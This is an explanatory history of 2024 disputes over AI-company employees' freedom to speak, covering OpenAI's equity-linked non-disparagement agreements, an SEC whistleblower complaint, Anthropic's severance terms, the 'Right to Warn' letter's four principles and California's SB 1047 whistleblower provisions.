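On Monday 13 May, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation. Within days, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led OpenAI's superalignment team together, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and people speculated for days about what he meant. On the morning of Friday 17 May, he explained that he worried OpenAI had shifted away from a culture focused on safety.

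Piper's first report appeared later that day and suggested why so few former OpenAI employees explained themselves. After publication, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to OpenAI understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

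Altman apologised on Saturday. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said the company had never used it, and called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the company was already changing the paperwork. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote.

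Staff were not satisfied with this. On 22 May, Altman and other executives answered questions about the agreements at a company meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That evening Vox published Piper's second report, with copies of the documents and the names of the executives who had signed them. OpenAI now said it would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and release most of the people already bound by them. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," it told Vox.

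On Thursday 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees individually. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted the message, which said the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed the exit agreement. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or the ban on recruiting its staff.

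### What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

The message removed the direct threat to cancel equity and, for most people, the ban on criticism. It left in place the duty of confidentiality employees had accepted when they joined.

OpenAI released former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to its statement to CNBC, which Quartz reproduced. Under a mutual provision, the company has also promised not to criticise the employee, so it would be odd for one side to cancel the agreement alone. OpenAI did not say how many people had such agreements. Outside observers guessed that they were mainly the senior staff who had left to found Anthropic. If so, the exception covered few people, but they included some of those best placed to judge how OpenAI handled safety.

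The largest gap concerned tender offers. Altman had promised that vested equity was safe, but OpenAI could keep that promise and still refuse to let someone sell. Vox asked whether OpenAI would use this power against former employees. A spokesperson answered that they had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. This addressed people who joined a competitor, but not the ones with reason to worry, who had criticised OpenAI or declined to sign its papers. In its May message, OpenAI did not promise them equal access to future sales.

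Some former staff and their supporters also asked whether OpenAI could take the release back. The company had sent a message saying what it would not enforce, but had not signed new contracts with the former employees. After apologising so publicly, OpenAI would have found it very hard to sue anyone for criticism. They worried more about quiet punishment that a former employee might not be able to prove.

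Outsiders could not easily check who was free to speak, since anyone still bound by an exit agreement might also be forbidden to say so. People therefore compiled the list of "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of gas. Former staff were to state publicly that they were under no such agreement, so readers could infer that those who stayed silent might still be bound. According to the list, Beth Barnes, who heads research at the AI evaluation organisation METR, was among those who reported that OpenAI had released them from their agreements.

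### Did Altman know?

Altman alone signed the incorporation documents, on 10 April 2023. They contained the clause under which former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a release, and the clauses giving OpenAI power over dismissed employees' units and over tender offers. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president for people, signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release with its non-disparagement term. Gizmodo concluded that the papers "suggest Altman did know".

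The signatures show that Altman was formally responsible for the clauses and could have known about them, but not that he read them. Chief executives sign many documents drafted by lawyers, and an incorporation document is long and technical. Kwon also took the blame in a message to staff that he had no obvious reason to expect Vox to publish. Altman's denial could also mean that he knew OpenAI had the legal power to cancel units but not that its staff were using this power to frighten people into signing.

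There are reasons to doubt even that narrower version. Cancelling vested equity is so rare in Silicon Valley that a lawyer would be unlikely to add such a clause without telling the client. OpenAI's leaders also saw many employees leave and say almost nothing critical, which might have made them curious about what those employees had signed. When Vox asked how the clauses could have entered the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer. After Kwon's team noticed the problem, exit papers dated 29 April 2024 and signed by Lightcap still contained similar language.

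Altman repeated his denial to staff at a company meeting, which Todor Markov, then an OpenAI researcher, later described in a court declaration. Vox published the documents almost immediately after the meeting, and Markov concluded that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", according to Futurism, a technology news site. Markov was one of twelve former employees who asked in April 2025 to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). The judge refused to admit their brief, partly because it made factual assertions instead of helping with the legal questions. Markov's account is good evidence of how the denial affected trust inside the company, but not of what Altman had read in 2023.

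The fairest conclusion is that Altman either knew about the clauses or signed documents without reading them that took away the savings of people who criticised him. The public evidence does not show which is true, although OpenAI's failure to explain the documents counts against him.

The evidence better supports OpenAI's other defence, that it never cancelled anyone's vested units. Piper found threats to cancel units, but no case in which the company did so. This matters to the former employees who kept their money, but the threats were still effective, because nearly everyone signed.

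### The complaint to the securities regulator

US securities law treats a threat of this kind as a possible offence in itself. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits anyone from impeding a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, expressly includes "threatening to enforce" a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled any equity therefore did not answer an accusation under this rule. The rules also cover privately held companies such as OpenAI, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024).

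One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC and followed it on 1 July 2024 with a letter to its chair, Gary Gensler, according to their lawyer, Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a source in Congress and published it on 13 July. The whistleblowers' law firm set out four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

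- OpenAI's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep secret the agreements that contained these violations.
- They had to give up payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

The sum at issue in the fourth allegation can be substantial. A whistleblower whose information leads to a successful SEC action can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when the penalties exceed $1 million.

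The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure term, make the company inform past and current employees of their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. They argued that OpenAI should be penalized despite its May reforms. Their letter cited the SEC's first case of this type, against the engineering company KBR in 2015. The SEC sanctioned KBR even though it had agreed to correct its wording and contact affected employees. In January 2024, the bank J.P. Morgan had agreed to pay $18 million for breaking the same rule.

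A victory at the SEC would still have done little to help someone who wanted to warn about a dangerous model. The rule protects communication with the commission about securities violations, such as misleading investors. It gives no right to speak to the press, or to tell any regulator about a risk that involves no violation of law. The complaint was a way to punish OpenAI for overly broad contracts, using a law Congress wrote with financial fraud in mind.

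Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, a long-standing advocate for whistleblowers, took up the matter in Congress. He said that OpenAI's practices seemed to have "a chilling effect", according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024). His staff spoke to OpenAI's staff twice in July and asked for records. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) sent Altman a list of questions and asked for answers within two weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of any new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had allowed it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The question about permission was central to the complaint, because employees who must ask their employer before reporting it will often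 not report at all. Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, also cited the exit terms in a separate letter to Altman.

No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public. In July 2024 the commission would not confirm that it had received a complaint, as is its usual practice. By March 2026 it was putting less emphasis on enforcing Rule 21F-17, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies. But it has not abandoned the rule. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting to the SEC, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

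### Anthropic's severance agreements

The scandal at OpenAI led people to ask what other AI companies made their staff sign. That summer Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote that he knew from private sources that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He knew of no case where Anthropic had threatened vested equity.

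Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed much of this in a public reply. He wrote that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had since decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He also stated that the company had never tied such an agreement to vested equity.

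An important difference was what people stood to lose by refusing to sign. Severance is usually extra money that a company offers employees it has dismissed or laid off, in return for waiving claims and perhaps for some discretion. Someone who turned down Anthropic's offer would typically have lost some weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned, whereas an OpenAI employee who refused was told that years of past earnings were at risk. The practice also seems to have reached fewer people at Anthropic. One person who resigned in June 2023 said Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement, while OpenAI presented its release as something everyone signed.

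The secrecy was harder to defend. McCandlish said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. A former employee replied that his own had explicitly forbidden it, and others accused McCandlish of misleading readers. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic did not deny making confidential non-disparagement agreements. A start-up founder in the discussion said that the severance templates he received from an investor and a law firm contained both clauses. By his account, companies use the confidentiality clause mainly to keep other staff from learning the financial terms, and the non-disparagement clause to protect their reputation. This makes it less likely that Anthropic set out to silence anyone about safety, but the agreements would have had much the same effect on an employee who wanted to speak about it.

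Critics also objected to the timing. Anthropic began revising its contracts about a week after OpenAI backed down, but told the public only when Habryka raised the subject. Its promise not to enforce the agreements covered safety concerns, and it did not at first say what would happen to people who criticised the company about other things. It did release the former employee who had contradicted McCandlish from his whole agreement, and said it would continue to honour mutual agreements.

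### Why OpenAI gave way

OpenAI said it had found the problem and was already fixing it. Kwon's message partly supports this, but the company was still sending out the old terms at the end of April and had told former employees nothing. Each of its concessions came shortly after a disclosure. On the day of Piper's first report, it promised not to cancel equity. It agreed to release former staff from their obligation to stay silent only when her second report appeared with the documents. It is hard to believe that OpenAI would have written to former employees that week without the press coverage.

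Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped make the reporting possible. Former employees who had signed could speak to a journalist only in secret and at the risk of losing their equity, but he could confirm under his own name what refusing had meant. Vox also had hundreds of pages of documents from other people, and these, more than his case, made Altman's first apology look inadequate.

Legal risk probably mattered less to the timing. The complaint to the SEC became public seven weeks after OpenAI had withdrawn the terms, and no court or agency had ordered the company to act. OpenAI's change of tactics towards the employee with a lawyer suggests that it had reason to doubt its legal position. That weakness would have made the agreements harder to defend once they were public, but it had existed since 2019.

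Anger among current staff best explains the speed of the withdrawal. Every employee expected to leave one day, and they had now learned that the company claimed the power to cancel the equity units that made up most of their earnings. Employees who were not particularly worried about AI safety had as much reason to object as those who were. The wish to protect their equity had helped unite staff behind Altman in November 2023, but six months later it set them against a policy he had signed. Their objections mainly benefited former colleagues who wanted to criticise him.

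## June 2024: the letter asking for a right to warn

After 23 May 2024, most former OpenAI employees could say publicly that they distrusted the company, but they still could not reveal the internal facts behind their distrust. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the freedom to reveal such facts too, within limits. Their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on all advanced AI companies to accept four principles about how staff may criticise their employer and disclose what they know. The signatories made no threats, unlike OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

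### The argument

The signatories claimed that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't. They wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that special governance structures are not enough to overcome them. They named no company here, but OpenAI was the obvious example, since its nonprofit board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within five days. In *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, Verma and Tiku recalled a May podcast interview with Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him. She claimed that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically just impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes worked. If she was right, even the people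 legally in charge of the company lacked the kind of information that the signatories wanted staff to be able to share.

The letter's next premise was that companies have little obligation to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and that some will not volunteer it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, illustrated this with the company's Preparedness Framework, its published plan for testing models for dangerous capabilities. In posts that Zvi reproduced, he called the plan thorough but warned that the teams carrying it out might not get enough time, and that outsiders had no good way to tell whether they did. An employee who saw OpenAI break its commitments could report it only to OpenAI.

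The signatories concluded that hardly anyone except current and former employees could hold the companies publicly accountable as long as governments did not oversee them effectively. If inspectors could demand the test results, the public would depend much less on individual employees coming forward.

The letter also argued that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone but the companies, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it focuses on illegal activity. The claim about whistleblower law is broadly right, though there are exceptions. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on proposed protections, cites a federal statute protecting railway workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith, and an Illinois law on substantial and specific dangers. Neither would have helped a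 researcher in San Francisco who was worried about a lawful product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that protections are generally stronger for public employees, whereas private companies build most of the large general-purpose models.

Some signatories wrote that they feared retaliation because of "the history of such cases across the industry". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, described one such case. According to Zvi's summary of his account, he gave the board a memo warning that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's model weights and algorithmic secrets. He said the personnel department formally warned him over it, and OpenAI later told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's official reason was a leak, and only Aschenbrenner's side of the conversation is public. If his account is accurate, OpenAI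 punished him for taking a security concern to its own directors, one of the most cautious ways an employee can raise one.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) concluded that protection from retaliation could make whistleblowers significantly more likely to report wrongdoing. The signatories also wanted to protect warnings about things that no law forbids, which that conclusion does not cover.

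### The first three principles

The signatories addressed their principles to companies, which could have adopted them without new legislation. William Saunders, a signatory who had left his job as a research engineer at OpenAI that February, discussed each principle in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He described them as "principles, not laws" and expected that anyone putting them into practice would have to work out more of the detail.

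Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". This covers more than cancelling equity. A company would also be hindering a vested benefit if it let a critic keep shares but excluded them from every tender offer, a power OpenAI had not promised in May to give up. CNBC, which Zvi quoted, reported that in at least two of OpenAI's tender offers former employees could sell only $2 million of equity while current employees could sell $10 million. The principle protects only criticism about risk, so it would not cover an employee who complained publicly about pay.

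The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise risk-related concerns with the company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signatories did not define "verifiably", but the natural meaning is that staff should be able to check that the company can't identify them. Saunders thought all the recipients should get a report at the same time, so that nobody inside the company could bury it. As an example of a bad system, he imagined a phone line to a single director who could identify callers and keep embarrassing reports quiet.

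The list includes an independent organisation because regulators might not exist or might lack the expertise. The organisation would have to keep the company's secrets, but Saunders suggested that it could still announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns about a particular issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. The public would then get a warning from an organisation with access to the evidence and no stake in the company.

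The third principle is that a company should support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with the other three recipients, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected. This asks for more than it seems to, because companies often treat everything non-public as confidential, including facts that would be useless to a competitor. Saunders gave the example of a company whose staff openly tell one another that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. Disclosing this would teach a rival nothing about the technology. A broad confidentiality agreement forbids the disclosure, but on his reading the third principle would allow it.

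He also gave examples of what would not count. A company does not have an open culture if it invites staff to post monthly updates on its safety work, "warts and all", and then quietly reprimands those who post bad news. An employee who uses those updates to attack her manager over something unrelated to the technology is not raising a risk-related concern.

### The fourth principle

Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share "risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to stay free to go to the public.

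Suppose a company has promised not to release any new model until it has finished testing whether the model can help with biological weapons. Priya runs the tests. Her managers cut the testing time from six weeks to one, and in that week the model gives useful answers to several dangerous questions. The company releases the model anyway. Priya now has three pieces of confidential information: the shortened schedule, the test scores, and the exact questions that produced the dangerous answers.

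If the company has an adequate channel, Priya must start there. Her anonymous report goes to the directors, a regulator and a group of outside experts. If the directors withdraw the model and complete the tests, the process has worked, and the fourth principle would not protect her if she then went to a newspaper. It would protect her if nobody responded. Saunders described a similar case, in which an employee waits the 30 days that company policy allows for a reply before talking to a reporter. Priya could then reveal that the company had cut the tests short, and perhaps the scores if nobody would believe her otherwise. She would have no good reason to reveal the questions, since they would help an attacker and add little to her case.

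If the company has only a hotline to its own legal department, it lacks an adequate channel as the signatories defined one, so Priya could go straight to the reporter, though she should still keep the questions to herself. The signatories evidently believed that employees were generally in this position in June 2024, since they complained that they could take their concerns only to the companies. A company that accepted the fourth principle that month would therefore have had to allow immediate public disclosure until it built an adequate channel. This gave it a strong reason to build one, and Zvi understood Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, to mean that the principle was intended to create that incentive.

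The principle does not settle some of the most important cases, because the signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. For example, the directors might tell Priya that they have read her report and think the risk is acceptable. She may feel that the process has failed, while they feel that it worked and she lost the argument. Or the release may be ten days away when company policy gives the directors 30 days to respond.

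They also included an exception for trade secrets in the third principle but not in the fourth. Saunders's commentary confirms the difference by listing the information at issue as all confidential information related to a concern. As a last resort, then, an employee could reveal how a system works if the warning made no sense without it. Most of the serious objections were to the fourth principle.

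### Who signed, and who organised them

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind.

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Current OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Former Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Current Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

Five of the signatories still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. The four at OpenAI stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. More surprisingly, two former OpenAI employees also withheld their names, even though in May, less than two weeks earlier, the company had released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. They may have been worried about future tender offers, their careers, or friends still at the company.

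Nobody signed as a current employee of Anthropic or Meta. Verma and Tiku presumably also listed Anthropic because Nanda had once worked there. He said he signed because any company trying to build artificial general intelligence should have to earn the public's trust, and because he wanted to show that the letter "was not just about singling out OpenAI". He said he was not signing to warn about anything at Google DeepMind, where he worked, or at his former employers.

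Three outside scientists endorsed the letter: Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computer science's highest award, and Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell called it "quite brave and effective, particularly as it's coming from the inside", according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The three endorsers gave the signatories scientific credibility but could not confirm what was happening inside the companies.

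Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the letter together, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Ziegler, an engineer at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021, said he had not been afraid to speak up internally. He had since come to worry that the commercial race was pushing OpenAI and its competitors to disregard risks, but said he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the companies to accept more oversight. Kokotajlo was much harsher, telling The New York Times, in a report the NZ Herald reprinted, that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing" to be first. He also put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent. Supporting the letter's four principles doesn't require sharing that estimate, but much of the press coverage was about him and OpenAI.

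The signatories' lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal documents. He offered to represent Kokotajlo for free after Vox exposed the exit agreements, and Kokotajlo passed his name on to others who felt the same way. By the week after the letter's publication, Lessig was representing 15 former OpenAI employees, up from ten a week earlier, according to Gazetteer SF. He argued that California law treats vested options as wages, so OpenAI could not make former staff sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep theirs. He was considering "every legal option", including a lawsuit. He would not say how much risk Kokotajlo was running by speaking publicly, and he acknowledged that all his clients worried about being held liable.

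### Trust inside the companies

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the signatories were making "a serious error". He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. But he argued that people at AI companies had long been free to talk publicly about catastrophic risk, with their leaders' support, because they respected a single rule against sharing confidential information. He predicted that a promise not to punish disclosure would give safety staff "carte blanche" to break that rule on their own judgement, and that product teams would then keep them out of sensitive meetings, leaving them with less knowledge and influence.

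Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with Achiam about the meetings. She wrote that colleagues had sought her out before product launches to ask about ethical concerns, knowing she might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that an employee can object strongly and still be invited to meetings. But she was describing objections made inside the company, whereas Achiam was worried about colleagues who might take what they heard to a newspaper.

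Employees may also have been less free than Achiam believed. Beth Barnes of METR, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that she and many others had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly except among a few people they trusted. She blamed confidentiality agreements first, then informal powers such as a company's ability to stop collaborating with a critic or to make life harder for the critic's friends on its staff. If she is right, following Achiam's one rule did not always keep people out of trouble.

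Zvi took a position between the two sides. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, though he doubted that companies would manage the third. He rejected Achiam's description of the fourth as carte blanche, but he expected the principle to do more harm than good as written. He thought no promise to tolerate such disclosures would be credible, and that the threat of them would do a lot of damage. He preferred to keep the rule against disclosure and rely on people to break it in an emergency and accept the consequences, although he thought it reasonable to ask that companies not sue them or have them blacklisted.

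The exit agreements suggest that this would produce very few warnings. When OpenAI put its employees' savings at stake, nearly all of them signed. Most warnings about new technology rest on incomplete evidence, which gives people even more reason to keep quiet.

Achiam was right that secrecy makes candour possible inside a company, and the fourth principle would put some strain on that candour. The strain will be smaller if staff can take safety concerns to independent experts bound by confidentiality, because they will then rarely need to go to a reporter and product teams will have less to fear from safety staff. Signing the letter did not make people unemployable. According to AIWI, Nanda continued to lead a research team at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and Ziegler later joined Anthropic. However, none of them had published a company's secrets, so their careers don't show what would happen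 to somebody who did.

### What counts as a risk, and who decides what to publish

Achiam also complained that the policy was "arbitrarily broad and underdefined". Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm, which covers almost any criticism of an AI product. The breadth was deliberate. Ziegler told the Associated Press that the signatories were concerned about fairness, misuse, job losses and manipulation as well as AI escaping human control, and Hilton hoped for support from people worried about any of these.

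A broad definition does little harm in the first two principles, because a company loses very little by letting former staff criticise its hiring software or letting somebody report a minor problem anonymously. But vagueness is a real weakness in the fourth principle, where the definition determines when an employee may publish confidential information.

Lawmakers could have used the narrower "substantial and specific danger" standard. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that such a danger may be very hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree widely about the risks and nobody can predict when they will appear. The paper describes a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would exclude complaints about small harms without requiring the employee to prove that a disaster was coming.

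Kokotajlo later supported something more precise. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he and Dean Ball, a policy writer much more sceptical of regulation, discussed their joint proposal. It would have companies publish safety plans and protect employees who tell the government that their employer is not following its plan. It would also let researchers speak candidly in public, provided they did not share intellectual property. An official can investigate whether a company broke its own plan, whereas "could cause harm" is a weak test. However, the employee protection would not cover someone who reports a danger that the plan failed to foresee.

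Even an employee with a genuine concern can misjudge what is safe to publish. Achiam warned that disclosures from AI companies can be "outright dangerous" however good the intentions, and Ball worried about exposing secrets that matter to national security. The signatories had partly anticipated this by ruling out unnecessary disclosure, and Saunders gave the bad example of an employee who ignores an available process and posts a rant containing intellectual property. But if her company provided no independent organisation, Priya would have to decide for herself which details were necessary, possibly while angry and frightened, and nobody can retract a dangerous detail once it is online. The signatories' best reply is again that such an organisation's experts could tell her which facts would alert the public and which would mainly help an attacker.

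### Few names and few details

Zvi, who was sympathetic, observed that the signatories were a small percentage of OpenAI's present and past employees. Nearly all of the company's staff had signed the November letter demanding Altman's return, but only four current employees signed this one. Tolga Bilge, whose comment Zvi quoted, found it remarkable that there were as many as four. Both reactions are reasonable. The November signatories had their executives and OpenAI's largest investor on their side, while anyone who signed in June risked a career for a set of principles. The low number does not prove that the other employees disagreed. But with so few signatures, the signatories could not claim to speak for the workforce, and OpenAI could ignore them without fearing that it would lose its researchers.

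Other critics asked why people who spoke of human extinction gave so little evidence. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, wrote that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. He found only one specific complaint in the New York Times report. Kokotajlo had said he was told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said Microsoft lacked approval from the companies' joint safety board, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. A Microsoft spokesperson told the newspaper at the time that the tests used no OpenAI model.

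Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was blunter in *The Open Letter*. He called it "baffling" that people who saw grave dangers had written about legal paperwork instead of bias, misinformation or loss of control. He argued that if they believed what they said, they should speak out now and accept the consequences.

Newton partly answered this himself by saying that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. Kokotajlo made the same point on the podcast Hard Fork, where he said it was "tricky" to give details. But he also said that nobody needs OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers of artificial general intelligence. This seems to undercut the letter, because if the public can already understand the dangers, it is not obvious why employees should have a right to disclose more.

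Hilton's example of the Preparedness Framework resolves most of this. Public research may be enough to show that very capable AI could be dangerous, but it cannot show what employees know and outsiders don't, such as whether a particular company ran the tests it promised or how its leaders reacted to the results. Hammond was asking people to risk being sued to prove that they should not have to take that risk. Still, staying within their contracts weakened the signatories' case, because they were asking readers to believe that important information was being withheld and could show them almost none of it.

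### The companies' first answers

OpenAI replied the same day, saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by directors and the company's safety leaders. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, also listed regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with the leadership. OpenAI did not accept or reject the four principles in any of these statements.

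All the measures OpenAI listed were internal. The hotline had opened in April, before the letter, and came closest to the second principle because staff could use it anonymously. But OpenAI (2026) later said that reports of possible violations go to its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, and that some may also reach the board's audit committee. The signatories had asked for a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation, because they did not trust the companies to judge complaints about themselves. Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments.

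Google declined to comment to The New York Times, and neither Google nor Anthropic immediately responded to The Washington Post. Askell mentioned in her exchange with Achiam that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its responsible scaling policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. She was giving her own opinion of the letter, not Anthropic's.

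## 2024 and 2025: staff letters on California's SB 1047 and OpenAI's restructuring

The right-to-warn signatories had asked AI companies to change their own rules, a request the companies were free to ignore. California's legislature could impose rules on them, and in the summer of 2024 it was considering Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced in February. Current and former staff of AI companies twice wrote publicly in support of the bill before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In 2025, former OpenAI employees turned to a federal court and two state attorneys general to keep the company under its nonprofit's control.

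### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered only the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an unofficial copy of a late version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would become responsible for the result if it spent over $10 million and used enough computing power doing so.

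Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from an AI system that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

SB 1047 would have required developers to protect a covered model against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol before training it. The protocol would have had to explain how the company would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, and the company would have had to publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them,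 and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations. The largest penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety. They went up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. A company that had spent $100 million on that computing power would have risked up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that.

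### The whistleblower provisions

The committee held its hearing on 18 June 2024, two weeks after the right-to-warn letter, and opened its analysis with three paragraphs from the letter. The bill already protected employees who told the attorney general that a developer was breaking the new rules. Wiener agreed to work on expanding this protection, and by August the bill also covered warnings about dangers even if no law had been broken. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* linked the expansion to the letter and to Vox's reports on OpenAI's exit agreements. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by non-disclosure agreements.

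Under the late version of the bill, the developer of a covered model could not use a contract to stop employees from giving information to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against those who did. Employees needed "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer was failing in its safety duties, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The second ground filled the gap in whistleblower law that the June signatories had complained about.

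The bill defined employees broadly enough to cover corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Anyone who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for a quick order against it. Developers would have had to tell staff about these rights and give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. They would also have had to send the person reporting monthly updates and, at least once a quarter, show each report to the officers and directors it did not implicate.

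In the earlier example, Priya, the tester whose managers cut short the checks for biological weapons, could have sent the attorney general all three pieces of confidential information, including the dangerous questions, without first trying an internal process. If the attorney general had then done nothing, the bill would not have protected her if she went to a newspaper. Only the officials could have published her complaint, after removing confidential information and anything likely to endanger the public.

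This was much less than the June signatories had asked for. The bill created no independent organisation to receive reports and no right to warn the public. It restricted non-disparagement agreements only where they would block a report to officials, so a company could still have paid a former employee not to criticise it publicly.

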